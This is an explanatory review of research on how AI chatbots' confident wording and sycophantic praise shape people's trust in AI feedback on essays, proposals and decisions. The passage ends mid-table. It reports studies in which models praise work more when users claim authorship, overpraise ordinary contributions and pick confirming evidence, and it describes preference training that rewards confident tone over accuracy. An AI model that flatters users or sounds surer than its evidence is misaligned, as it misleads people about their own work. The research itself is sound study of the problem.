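Part of the reason for overconfident wording may be the way developers train chatbots. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, a separate model called a reward model learns to score replies so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

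where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that score highly.

Suppose raters compare two assessments of an essay that reach the same verdict, one written bluntly and the other hedged with phrases that express doubt. If 60% choose the blunt version, its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot can gain that advantage on every essay by dropping its hedges, without becoming more accurate. Raters could penalise a confident mistake if they knew the examiner's mark, but without it they could judge only how the assessment reads.

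People seem to prefer confident systems. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people play a trivia game with two AI agents whose answers they never saw. For another round, 74% would choose to play with the agent that usually sounded sure, and 39.8% with the one that usually sounded unsure. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that people rated an AI system as more useful when its stated confidence was high, and also when its confidence was well calibrated, so a preference for confidence need not always work against accuracy. Neither study trained a model on these preferences, and neither can show how much of any chatbot's tone comes from training.

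### When wording is the only clue

Zhou and colleagues hid the AI's answers to test how much people would rely on its wording alone. Participants saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer or say they would look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. The team ran three experiments with 50 people in each.

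The phrases came from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which collected the expressions of certainty and doubt that chat models commonly produce and tested how people respond to them. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I am sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between doubt and certainty is far too large to be chance.

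Zhou and colleagues left plain statements such as "The answer is..." out of their game because people in earlier work had rarely overridden them. A comment on an essay or proposal such as "Your argument is clear and well supported" is also a plain statement, and a reader may take it as certain even though it contains no claim of certainty.

People can also rely on the same phrase more or less depending on how confident the AI usually sounds. In one experiment, one agent mixed confident phrases with moderate ones such as "I think it's", while another mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the second agent. The significance test appears to treat 1,000 computer resamples of the data as separate observations, which would make almost any difference look statistically significant. The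 experiment also had only 50 participants, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, an author used to a confident chatbot may read "I think this is ready" as a warning, while someone used to a hesitant one may read it as approval.

The wording mattered much more than the subject of the question. For three of the five subjects tested, the table shows the share of answers that people relied on.

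| Opening of the reply | Mathematics | Philosophy | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Doubtful | 14.6% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

People relied somewhat more on answers about mathematics, perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation. But confident wording was nearly as effective in philosophy, which is closer to what many students write essays about.

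When an agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", people rated it as much warmer but relied on it only 1.7 percentage points more often. The paper's summary also reports that people relied 30% more on systems they considered more competent. That figure compares participants who formed different opinions of the same agent, so it does not show that a greeting can raise reliance by 30%.

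### Hedges on answers that people can read

The trivia game probably exaggerates the importance of wording, since people normally see the answer itself and can often check it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic setting. Its 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw responses adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources, and half of the responses were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the responses. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me...", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like..."

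| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Agreement without AI is the share of people who reached the same answer as the AI on their own. First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could have been due to chance.

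Comparing hedged and unhedged responses within each group complicates the conclusion that "I'm not sure" is a stronger warning than "It's not clear". Adding an impersonal hedge to a response cut agreement with it from 84.7% to 70.9%. Adding a first-person hedge cut agreement only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that was not significant. People who saw first-person hedges seem to have become more sceptical of the whole system, including its unhedged answers.

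Participants' explanations fit that reading. In the first-person group, 20.7% thought the AI expressed doubt because of its own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly on that measure but not on agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that one works better than the other is weak.

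Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether a response was wrong. It could still help by prompting people to look further. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions with hedged responses and 23.0% of the others.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
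|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. Impersonal hedges produced a gain of 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of 11.7 points when it was right. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, random impersonal hedging would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point would be about 74%. These rough estimates show why a chatbot that hedges where it is likely to be mistaken would be better than one that adds "I may be wrong" to every assessment.

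Fregosi and colleagues found the same trade-off when the AI stated its confidence. People were more likely to accept its recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong. Low or miscalibrated confidence led them to reject accurate recommendations.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether matching an answer's wording to the model's internal confidence would help. In their second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For all three models, each step down in expressed confidence lowered people's belief that the answer was right. Some of the doubtful explanations also gave reasons for the doubt, so they differed from the confident ones in more than tone.

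The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using data they had already collected, so no participant used a system that chose its wording this way.

Even in the matched cases, people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually had no better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which probably explains why hedges improved their answers. An author who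 reads "I'm not sure that this section works" is in a similar position to Kim and colleagues' participants if she has a supervisor or colleague to ask, and to the multiple-choice participants if she doesn't.

### Length, and confidence that nobody stated

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw answers with only an expression of confidence, about nine words in all. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

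Longer explanations did not help participants spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference. Chatbots' assessments of essays often run to several hundred words, with headings and separate comments on structure, evidence and style. If the effect of length carries over, readers would find such an assessment more credible than a one-line verdict, even when both came from the same faulty judgement.

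People may also attribute confidence to an AI that has expressed none. In seven experiments in *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Colombatto and Fleming asked people to judge how confident humans and AI systems were in their decisions. Participants used cues such as response time, but they attributed more confidence to the AI than to a human even when the two behaved identically. The effect held for visual perception and general knowledge but was smaller for categorising emotions, a more subjective task. In a further experiment, they traced the effect to people's prior beliefs about what humans and AI can do.

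Removing confident phrases from a chatbot's assessments would therefore not completely remove the impression of confidence. An author who already believes that chatbots judge writing well may read certainty into a neutral comment. The effect was weaker on the subjective task, so it may also be weaker for essays, although judging an essay differs from naming an emotion.

### Wrong advice without a change of tone

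Two recent sets of experiments found that people often follow a chatbot's wrong answers and become more confident as a result. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either a right or a wrong answer to each question.

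Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the questions. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they answered about 46% of questions correctly without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* reports that, across the experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Using the chatbot made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Both paying participants for right answers and giving them feedback after each question did not remove the damage from wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, as were those who scored lower on reasoning ability and enjoyed effortful thinking less.

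In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people would decline to answer questions when they did not know the answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants were not warned of this and might reasonably have expected a chatbot to do better.

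In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
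| Experiment 3, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 3, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 4, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 4, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 5, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 5, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, and the results were much the same. Payment made people somewhat more accurate when they had AI advice, and they asked for advice less often when it was optional. But they were still far less willing to decline than people without AI.

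The third experiment also measured participants' own confidence. Without AI or payment, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, and they got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their confidence rose to 75.9, while the share they got right fell to 10%. The comparison is rough because questions people declined to answer count as not right, but people went from fairly well calibrated on average to extremely overconfident. Some must also have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones, since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right.

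Neither set of experiments can show that a confident tone caused these results. Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot was right, and Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had access to AI advice and whether accurate answers earned money. Isolating the effect of tone would require showing some participants the same wrong answer in hesitant wording. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether people followed the advice because they trusted AI in general, because typing in a ready-made answer took less effort than thinking of one, or because the wording persuaded them. Marcoccia and colleagues do not choose among such explanations.

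Kim and colleagues varied the wording in their experiment, which gives a rough idea of how much tone might explain. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI answered 64.7% correctly, while people who saw its responses without hedges answered only 33.0% correctly. When a wrong response carried a hedge, accuracy was 52.0% if the hedge was in the first person and 48.0% if it was impersonal. Hedging therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy or slightly more, but even hedged wrong answers left people 13 to 17 points less accurate than those with no AI.

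### From factual questions to judgements of quality

The experiments by Kim, Steyvers, Zhou, Shaw, Marcoccia and their colleagues all used questions with a right answer. None varied the tone of feedback on a person's own essay, resume or proposal, or of a recommendation about whom to hire. Their results make it plausible that confident wording would affect people's trust in such assessments, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much.

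Kim and colleagues chose medical questions that most people could not answer, and few people remember what colour a cartoon turtle was. An author, by contrast, has read her own essay many times and usually has an opinion of it. She may be harder to sway than someone with no idea of the answer, especially when the chatbot disagrees with her. When it agrees with her, confident wording might settle any doubts she had left.

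Confidence is also harder to separate from the verdict in an assessment than in a factual answer. "I'm certain it's Tallinn" and "I think it's Tallinn" give the same answer and differ only in certainty. But "This is an outstanding proposal" is both more confident and more favourable than "This seems a fairly good proposal", so an author who prefers the first comment may be responding to the better verdict. An experiment would have to vary the two separately, giving favourable and unfavourable verdicts in both confident and hedged wording. Authors might react differently to the same hedge depending on the verdict, perhaps ignoring it in a favourable assessment but giving it great weight in an unfavourable one.

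A hedge about a fact signals that the reader should look it up. A search can't show whether an introduction is engaging, but doubtful wording might still be useful for the parts of an assessment that an author can check, such as whether a citation exists or whether a proposal meets the funder's page limit.

The findings may apply more directly to decision-makers than to authors. A recruiter opening a stranger's resume has no earlier opinion of it, which makes her more like the participants in these experiments. She can check the AI's recommendation by reading the resume, but she may not. Kim and colleagues' participants had links to the sources, yet they clicked on one for only about a third of the questions.

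## Praise from models and what it does to people's view of their own work

A chatbot can mislead an author by praising their work too much, even if it doesn't sound overconfident. Sycophantic praise is hard to detect when nobody knows how good the work is. Even then, one way to detect it is to test whether a model rates the same text more highly when the user has a stake in it.

### How a claim of authorship changes the comments

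Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. A neutral prompt asked only for comments. Each of the other prompts added that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than those from the neutral prompt. The text stayed the same, so any consistent difference had to come from the added statement. The models often gave more positive comments when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative ones when users said they disliked it.

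Those models are now obsolete, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-4o as the judge. They tested the model both as it normally behaves and when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The table shows how often the comments were more positive than the neutral ones, excluding ties. A rate of 50% would mean the statement made no difference.

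| Statement added to the prompt | Normal behaviour | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the text | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" the text | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" the text | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" the text | 2.2% | 7.1% |

If models respond to essays and proposals as they did to these texts, an author who mentions that the work is hers will usually get warmer comments than if she had said nothing. Her stated opinion of the work affects the comments even more than her authorship does, so an anxious student who says she hates her draft may get comments that are too harsh.

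These percentages measure how often the comments became warmer, but not by how much, so one extra kind word counts the same as a glowing review. The test also cannot show which version is right, since the neutral comments may have been too severe. A good teacher might choose gentler words for a student's own essay and still give it the same mark. Neither study tested whether a claim of authorship would raise a mark.

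Training on human preferences may partly explain models' flattery, as it may their confident wording. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. Developers can respond to obvious flattery, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, but Naveed and Fain still found a strong tendency to flatter in a much newer model.

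### Praise compared with what the work deserves

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether praise is excessive. A language model first labels each sentence of a reply as praise or not and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. "That's correct" gets a low score, while calling an observation exceptionally insightful gets a high one. The sum of these scores is the observed praise, P.

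The benchmark then estimates how much praise the user has earned. This depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and the quality expected from that user, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)).

W is the warranted praise, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the constants α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements about which replies were too flattering. Excess praise is P − W, or zero if the reply contains less praise than is warranted. The benchmark calculates this separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, then combines the three.

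As an example with invented numbers, suppose that α is 2, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 5. A chatbot's comments on an argument contain two sentences of praise, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, so the observed praise is 1.2. The argument has a quality of 0.5. If a pupil with an expected quality of 0.3 wrote it, the warranted praise is about 1.5 and there is no excess. If a professor with an expected quality of 0.8 wrote it, the warranted praise is about 0.4 and the excess is about 0.8.

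The benchmark can therefore count praise as excessive even when it is true. In one of its examples, a chatbot tells an engineer "Great work!" for solving a simple sum correctly. That may be patronising, but it does not mislead the engineer about the answer. An author who wants to know how her proposal compares with others needs praise that matches the proposal's quality, whatever her experience. By that standard, the benchmark may overstate how much excessive praise experts receive and understate it for beginners.

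The benchmark covers mathematics, economics and chemistry questions, moral reasoning, and statements that sound profound but mean little. Half of the tests included only the user's contribution, and in the other half the user added "What do you think?"

| Replies with excessive praise | Overall | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
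| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

All four models gave excessive praise more often when the user asked for an opinion, as people always do when they ask a chatbot to assess an essay or resume. Each model's overall figure matches the average of its other two figures, except for GPT-5.4, whose other two average about 11%.

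The subject made a much larger difference. Claude praised too much in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning. The moral reasoning figures for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were 53.9% and 67.7%. Human annotators also found far more excessive praise in moral reasoning than in science and mathematics, though their figure for Claude was lower, at 29.6%. The benchmark contains no student essays, resumes or grant proposals. Moral reasoning is probably the closest match to an essay or proposal, because both involve written arguments whose quality is a matter of judgement.

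Models most often overpraised work for its insight, describing ordinary contributions as unusually nuanced, original or sophisticated. This could easily mislead a grant applicant, because funders often want original ideas and she may have no other quick way to find out whether hers is original.

Praise also varied much less than quality did. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by how much praise the user had earned. Average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The exact gap depends on the fitted constants, but weak and strong contributions got fairly similar praise. Praise this uniform would lead the author of a weak essay to overrate it.

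What counts as too much praise is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced American schoolteachers, untrained in the benchmark's rules, labelled some of the replies. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the researchers at an average kappa of 0.45. Even this limited check is unusual. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed earlier ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none measured how people perceive the replies.

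### Why less agreement may not mean less praise

A chatbot can praise an essay while disagreeing with its conclusion, or agree without offering praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, investigated whether the two behaviours are also separate inside a model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for replies that contained praise and subtracted the average for other replies, which gave them a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to praise. They did the same for agreement with false claims and for agreement with true ones.

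The praise direction was almost at right angles to both agreement directions. The researchers then added a multiple of one direction to the model's internal numbers as it generated a reply. Adding the praise direction made praise much more common but hardly changed how often the model agreed with users. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims but had little effect on praise. The results were similar in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

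These experiments mostly used simple facts and arithmetic, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5. The praise consisted of phrases like "You are fantastic", and the researchers did not separate deserved praise from undeserved. The results show that models can represent praise and agreement separately, but they do not identify a mechanism specific to sycophantic praise.

Naveed and Fain compared their normal model with a version that had strong instructions to agree with users and validate them. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged answers to factual questions, the agreeable version's final accuracy was 8.7%, compared with 59.6% for the normal model. But claiming to have written a text made the two versions' comments more positive at almost the same rate, in 80.8% of comparisons for the agreeable version and 79.5% for the normal one. Training a chatbot to stop giving in on facts may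 therefore do little to change its praise for essays.

### Experiments with people's own documents

*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on how writers respond to praise of their own work. The researchers asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job creating social media content. Three to seven days later, the participants received feedback and revised their letters. GPT-4 wrote the feedback, under instructions to be strict and harsh, but the researchers did not tell participants where it came from until the end.

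GPT-4 also wrote a positive summary of about 50 words for slightly more than half of the participants. These summaries kept the criticism but presented it as a chance to improve, and one called the letter a promising foundation. All participants also saw a score for their letter, either 4 or 2 out of 5. The researchers assigned these scores at random, so a high score was no evidence that the letter was good.

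After revising, participants rated their own effort, the quality of the letter and their confidence that it met the goals. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose also marked the letters.

| | With positive summary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating of their revision (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 5.15 |
| Independent raters' mark (4 to 20) | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Perceived fairness of the feedback (1 to 7) | 6.17 | 5.45 |

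The positive summary raised people's opinion of their revision but did not detectably improve the letter. The rating combined effort, quality and confidence, so some of the increase may reflect a belief that they had worked harder. That belief would also have been doubtful, because the summary did not detectably change how much they revised.

People randomly shown a score of 4 out of 5 changed their letters less than those shown 2 out of 5. The average similarity between the old and new versions was 0.87 after a high score and 0.81 after a low one, where 1 means that both versions use the same words in the same proportions. An undeserved high mark can therefore lead an author to revise less. In this case the extra revision brought little benefit, as the independent marks averaged about 13.4 after a low score and 13.0 after a high one, a difference that could be due to chance.

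The study could not show whether praise leads people to stop revising altogether, because participants had to lengthen their letters to at least 280 words and so could not submit their first drafts unchanged. Outside the study, an applicant whose letter gets 4 out of 5 may decide that it is finished.

Yang and colleagues also measured people's confidence in their ability to write such letters, before and after the feedback. Confidence tended to fall in all four groups, and neither the summary nor the score made a detectable difference. A high score did not reliably prevent harsh comments from lowering confidence. But this measure was about their skill, and people might change their opinion of one letter without changing their opinion of themselves as writers.

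Naveed and Fain also had people revise their own writing. Their 198 participants each drafted two emails, one complaining about an order for headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and got at least two rounds of feedback on each email from a version of GPT-5.4-mini. Some used the normal model, some used one that put accuracy first, and others used a mildly or strongly sycophantic one.

People with the accuracy-first model added an average of 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 6.7 for those with the mildly sycophantic model and just under nine for those with the normal and strongly sycophantic models. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which feedback the writers had received. Average marks rose by between 0.24 and 0.34, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between the groups. These emails were short and simple, whereas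 a long proposal leaves much more room for praise to hide a serious problem. Every version of the model also had instructions to give feedback on the writing, so even the sycophantic versions may have made useful suggestions.

Neither experiment reports how writers rated the same draft before and after an AI assessment. To measure the effect of praise directly, researchers would need to have writers mark their own drafts, show them a favourable, unfavourable or neutral assessment, and have them mark the drafts again. Comparing both sets of marks with those of independent readers would show whether the assessment had made the writers' judgments more accurate.

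### Evidence from personal conflicts and politics

Most other experiments on sycophancy concern people's conduct or opinions, so they apply to authors only by analogy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It tested how AI advice affects people in personal conflicts. In two of its three experiments, participants imagined a dispute in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they chatted with a model about a conflict from their own lives. The AI either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

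| Change on a 7-point scale after endorsement, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Like an author, a person discussing her own conflict has a stake in the answer and already has an opinion. The effect on conviction was smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own conflicts, though still substantial. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so part of each difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The results show how much people's views depended on the verdict, but not how far endorsement raised conviction above its starting level.

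In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not detectably change the effect of endorsement. If the same is true of feedback on writing, removing compliments and exclamation marks from a chatbot's comments would do little good when its assessment of the work is too favourable.

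Endorsement also made people trust the AI more. In the first and third experiments, trust in its ability was 6 to 8% higher after endorsement than after disapproval, and trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher. People were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. In the second experiment, participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but endorsement affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. Telling an author that praise comes from an AI may therefore make her more sceptical of the AI without correcting her view of her essay.

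Agreement from an AI may appeal to people partly because it seems fair. Participants often described the endorsing AI as objective or honest. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in three experiments on political conversations, with 3,285 people and four language models. People saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. An author who already thinks her essay is excellent might likewise see praise as fair and criticism as a sign that the chatbot has misunderstood her.

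After discussing politics with a sycophantic chatbot, people were also more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is some evidence that agreement about one subject can raise people's general opinion of themselves, but it does not show that praise for an essay makes its author overrate the essay. The study was a preprint that had not passed peer review when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

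Rathje and colleagues separated two effects of sycophancy. Validation made conversations more enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made people's views more extreme and more certain. A compliment such as "What a thoughtful essay!" may therefore affect an author's judgement less than a list of five strengths and no weaknesses.

### How selective feedback raises confidence

A one-sided selection of evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose an author's proposal isn't ready to submit, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. She assumes that 80% of the comments on a ready proposal would be favourable, compared with 40% on an unready one.

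She starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that the proposal is ready. A favourable comment is twice as likely if the proposal is ready as if it isn't, so it doubles those odds. An unfavourable comment is three times as likely if the proposal isn't ready, so it divides the odds by three. The table compares five typical comments from an honest chatbot with five from one that chooses comments to fit her belief that the proposal is ready.

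| Invented numbers | Favourable | Unfavourable | Final odds | Her belief that it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot | 2 | 3 | 1.5 × 2² ÷ 3³ = 0.22 | 18% |
| Chatbot that fits her belief | 4 | 1 | 1.5 × 2⁴ ÷ 3 = 8 | 89% |

Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but she wrongly treats the second chatbot's comments as evidence about the proposal, when the chatbot selected them to fit what she had told it. More comments of the same kind would make her even more certain.

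Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about the average person. Write d₀ for the evidence people start with, d₁ for the chatbot's feedback and h for any hypothesis. If each person states a hypothesis in proportion to how likely it seems, and the chatbot samples feedback to fit that hypothesis, then

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The feedback doesn't change the average belief. Suppose 100 authors each start out believing there is a 60% chance that their proposal is ready, and 60 of them tell the chatbot that it is ready while 40 say that it isn't. The feedback tends to make both groups surer of what they said, but the average belief across all 100 stays at 60%, and they become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

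This proof applies to a chatbot that follows the user's opinion in either direction. One that praised every proposal would also make the 40 pessimists more confident that their proposals were ready, so the average belief would rise. The proof also assumes that people don't know the feedback is biased. An author who expected praise regardless of quality should give it little weight.

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with help from GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but it is tempting to guess a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then saw another set of numbers from the chatbot. Someone who guessed "up by two" would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would show that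 the guess was too narrow.

| How the chatbot chose or presented the numbers | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Instructions to validate the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a comparable amount. People who saw random sets were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the ordinary chatbot. However, 16.1% of the random-set group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If people who were struggling tended to drop out, the random sets would look more helpful than they were. The difference in the planned comparison between sets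 that fitted people's guesses and sets that contradicted them could also have been due to chance.

The chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct did no worse than the ordinary one. The choice of evidence seems to have been what mattered, as in the political experiments. An author looking for the equivalent of 2, 8, 14 could ask for the strongest reason for a panel to reject her proposal, though a number puzzle cannot show how well this would work.

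People can also become overconfident when a chatbot doesn't praise them. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment on film details, people with AI advice became far more confident while getting fewer answers right. So if an author becomes more confident after using a chatbot, praise isn't necessarily the cause.

### When encouragement helps

Some writers need encouragement more than an exact verdict. A student who hears only about her essay's faults may stop working on it, and someone who underrates herself may never apply. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that praise from AI can make people more confident in their abilities in the short term, but that repeated and excessive praise can lead to overconfidence.

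Research on praise between people suggests that praise can be encouraging without being inflated. Vennemeyer and colleagues base their benchmark on a 2002 review by Henderlong and Lepper, which concluded that praise helps when people see it as sincere and deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues also cite studies linking praise for effort or method to greater persistence, and praise for personal qualities to self-worth that depends on success. A chatbot could praise a student for the way she reworked her argument and still tell her that the essay is a low 2:2.

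The cover letter experiment gives this view some support. Adding a positive summary to harsh feedback, without removing any of the criticism, made the feedback seem fairer and left people feeling more competent and more in control of their revisions. One participant who got no summary felt attacked by the feedback and made only a few changes. On average, though, the summary did not lead people to revise more or write better letters, but it did raise their opinion of the letters they wrote. Encouragement may therefore make people's view of their own work less accurate even when it doesn't hide any criticism.

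Yang and colleagues observed only one round of revision, so they could not test whether encouragement keeps people writing or applying over several months. If it does, some exaggerated praise might do more good than harm for an applicant who would otherwise give up, especially when another application takes only an evening. It would be more harmful to someone with a single chance at a grant, who needs to find the gap in her budget before the panel does.

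## Experiments with authors who act on AI suggestions

Tao and colleagues directly tested over-reliance on AI feedback by giving students both sound and deliberately flawed suggestions on their own proposals.

### Sound and flawed suggestions for the same proposal

The experiment took place during class in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to take a position in a debate about teaching methods and propose a way to test it with educational data. The drafts averaged 359 words, and 46% of students said they had used AI while drafting, mostly to improve the writing. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Each flawed suggestion was paired with a sound one on the same topic (theory, data, analysis or writing).

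The table describes the four flaws. The examples are invented and refer to a proposal to test whether pupils learn more if they attempt problems before the teacher explains the method.

| Flaw | What was wrong with the suggestion | Invented example |
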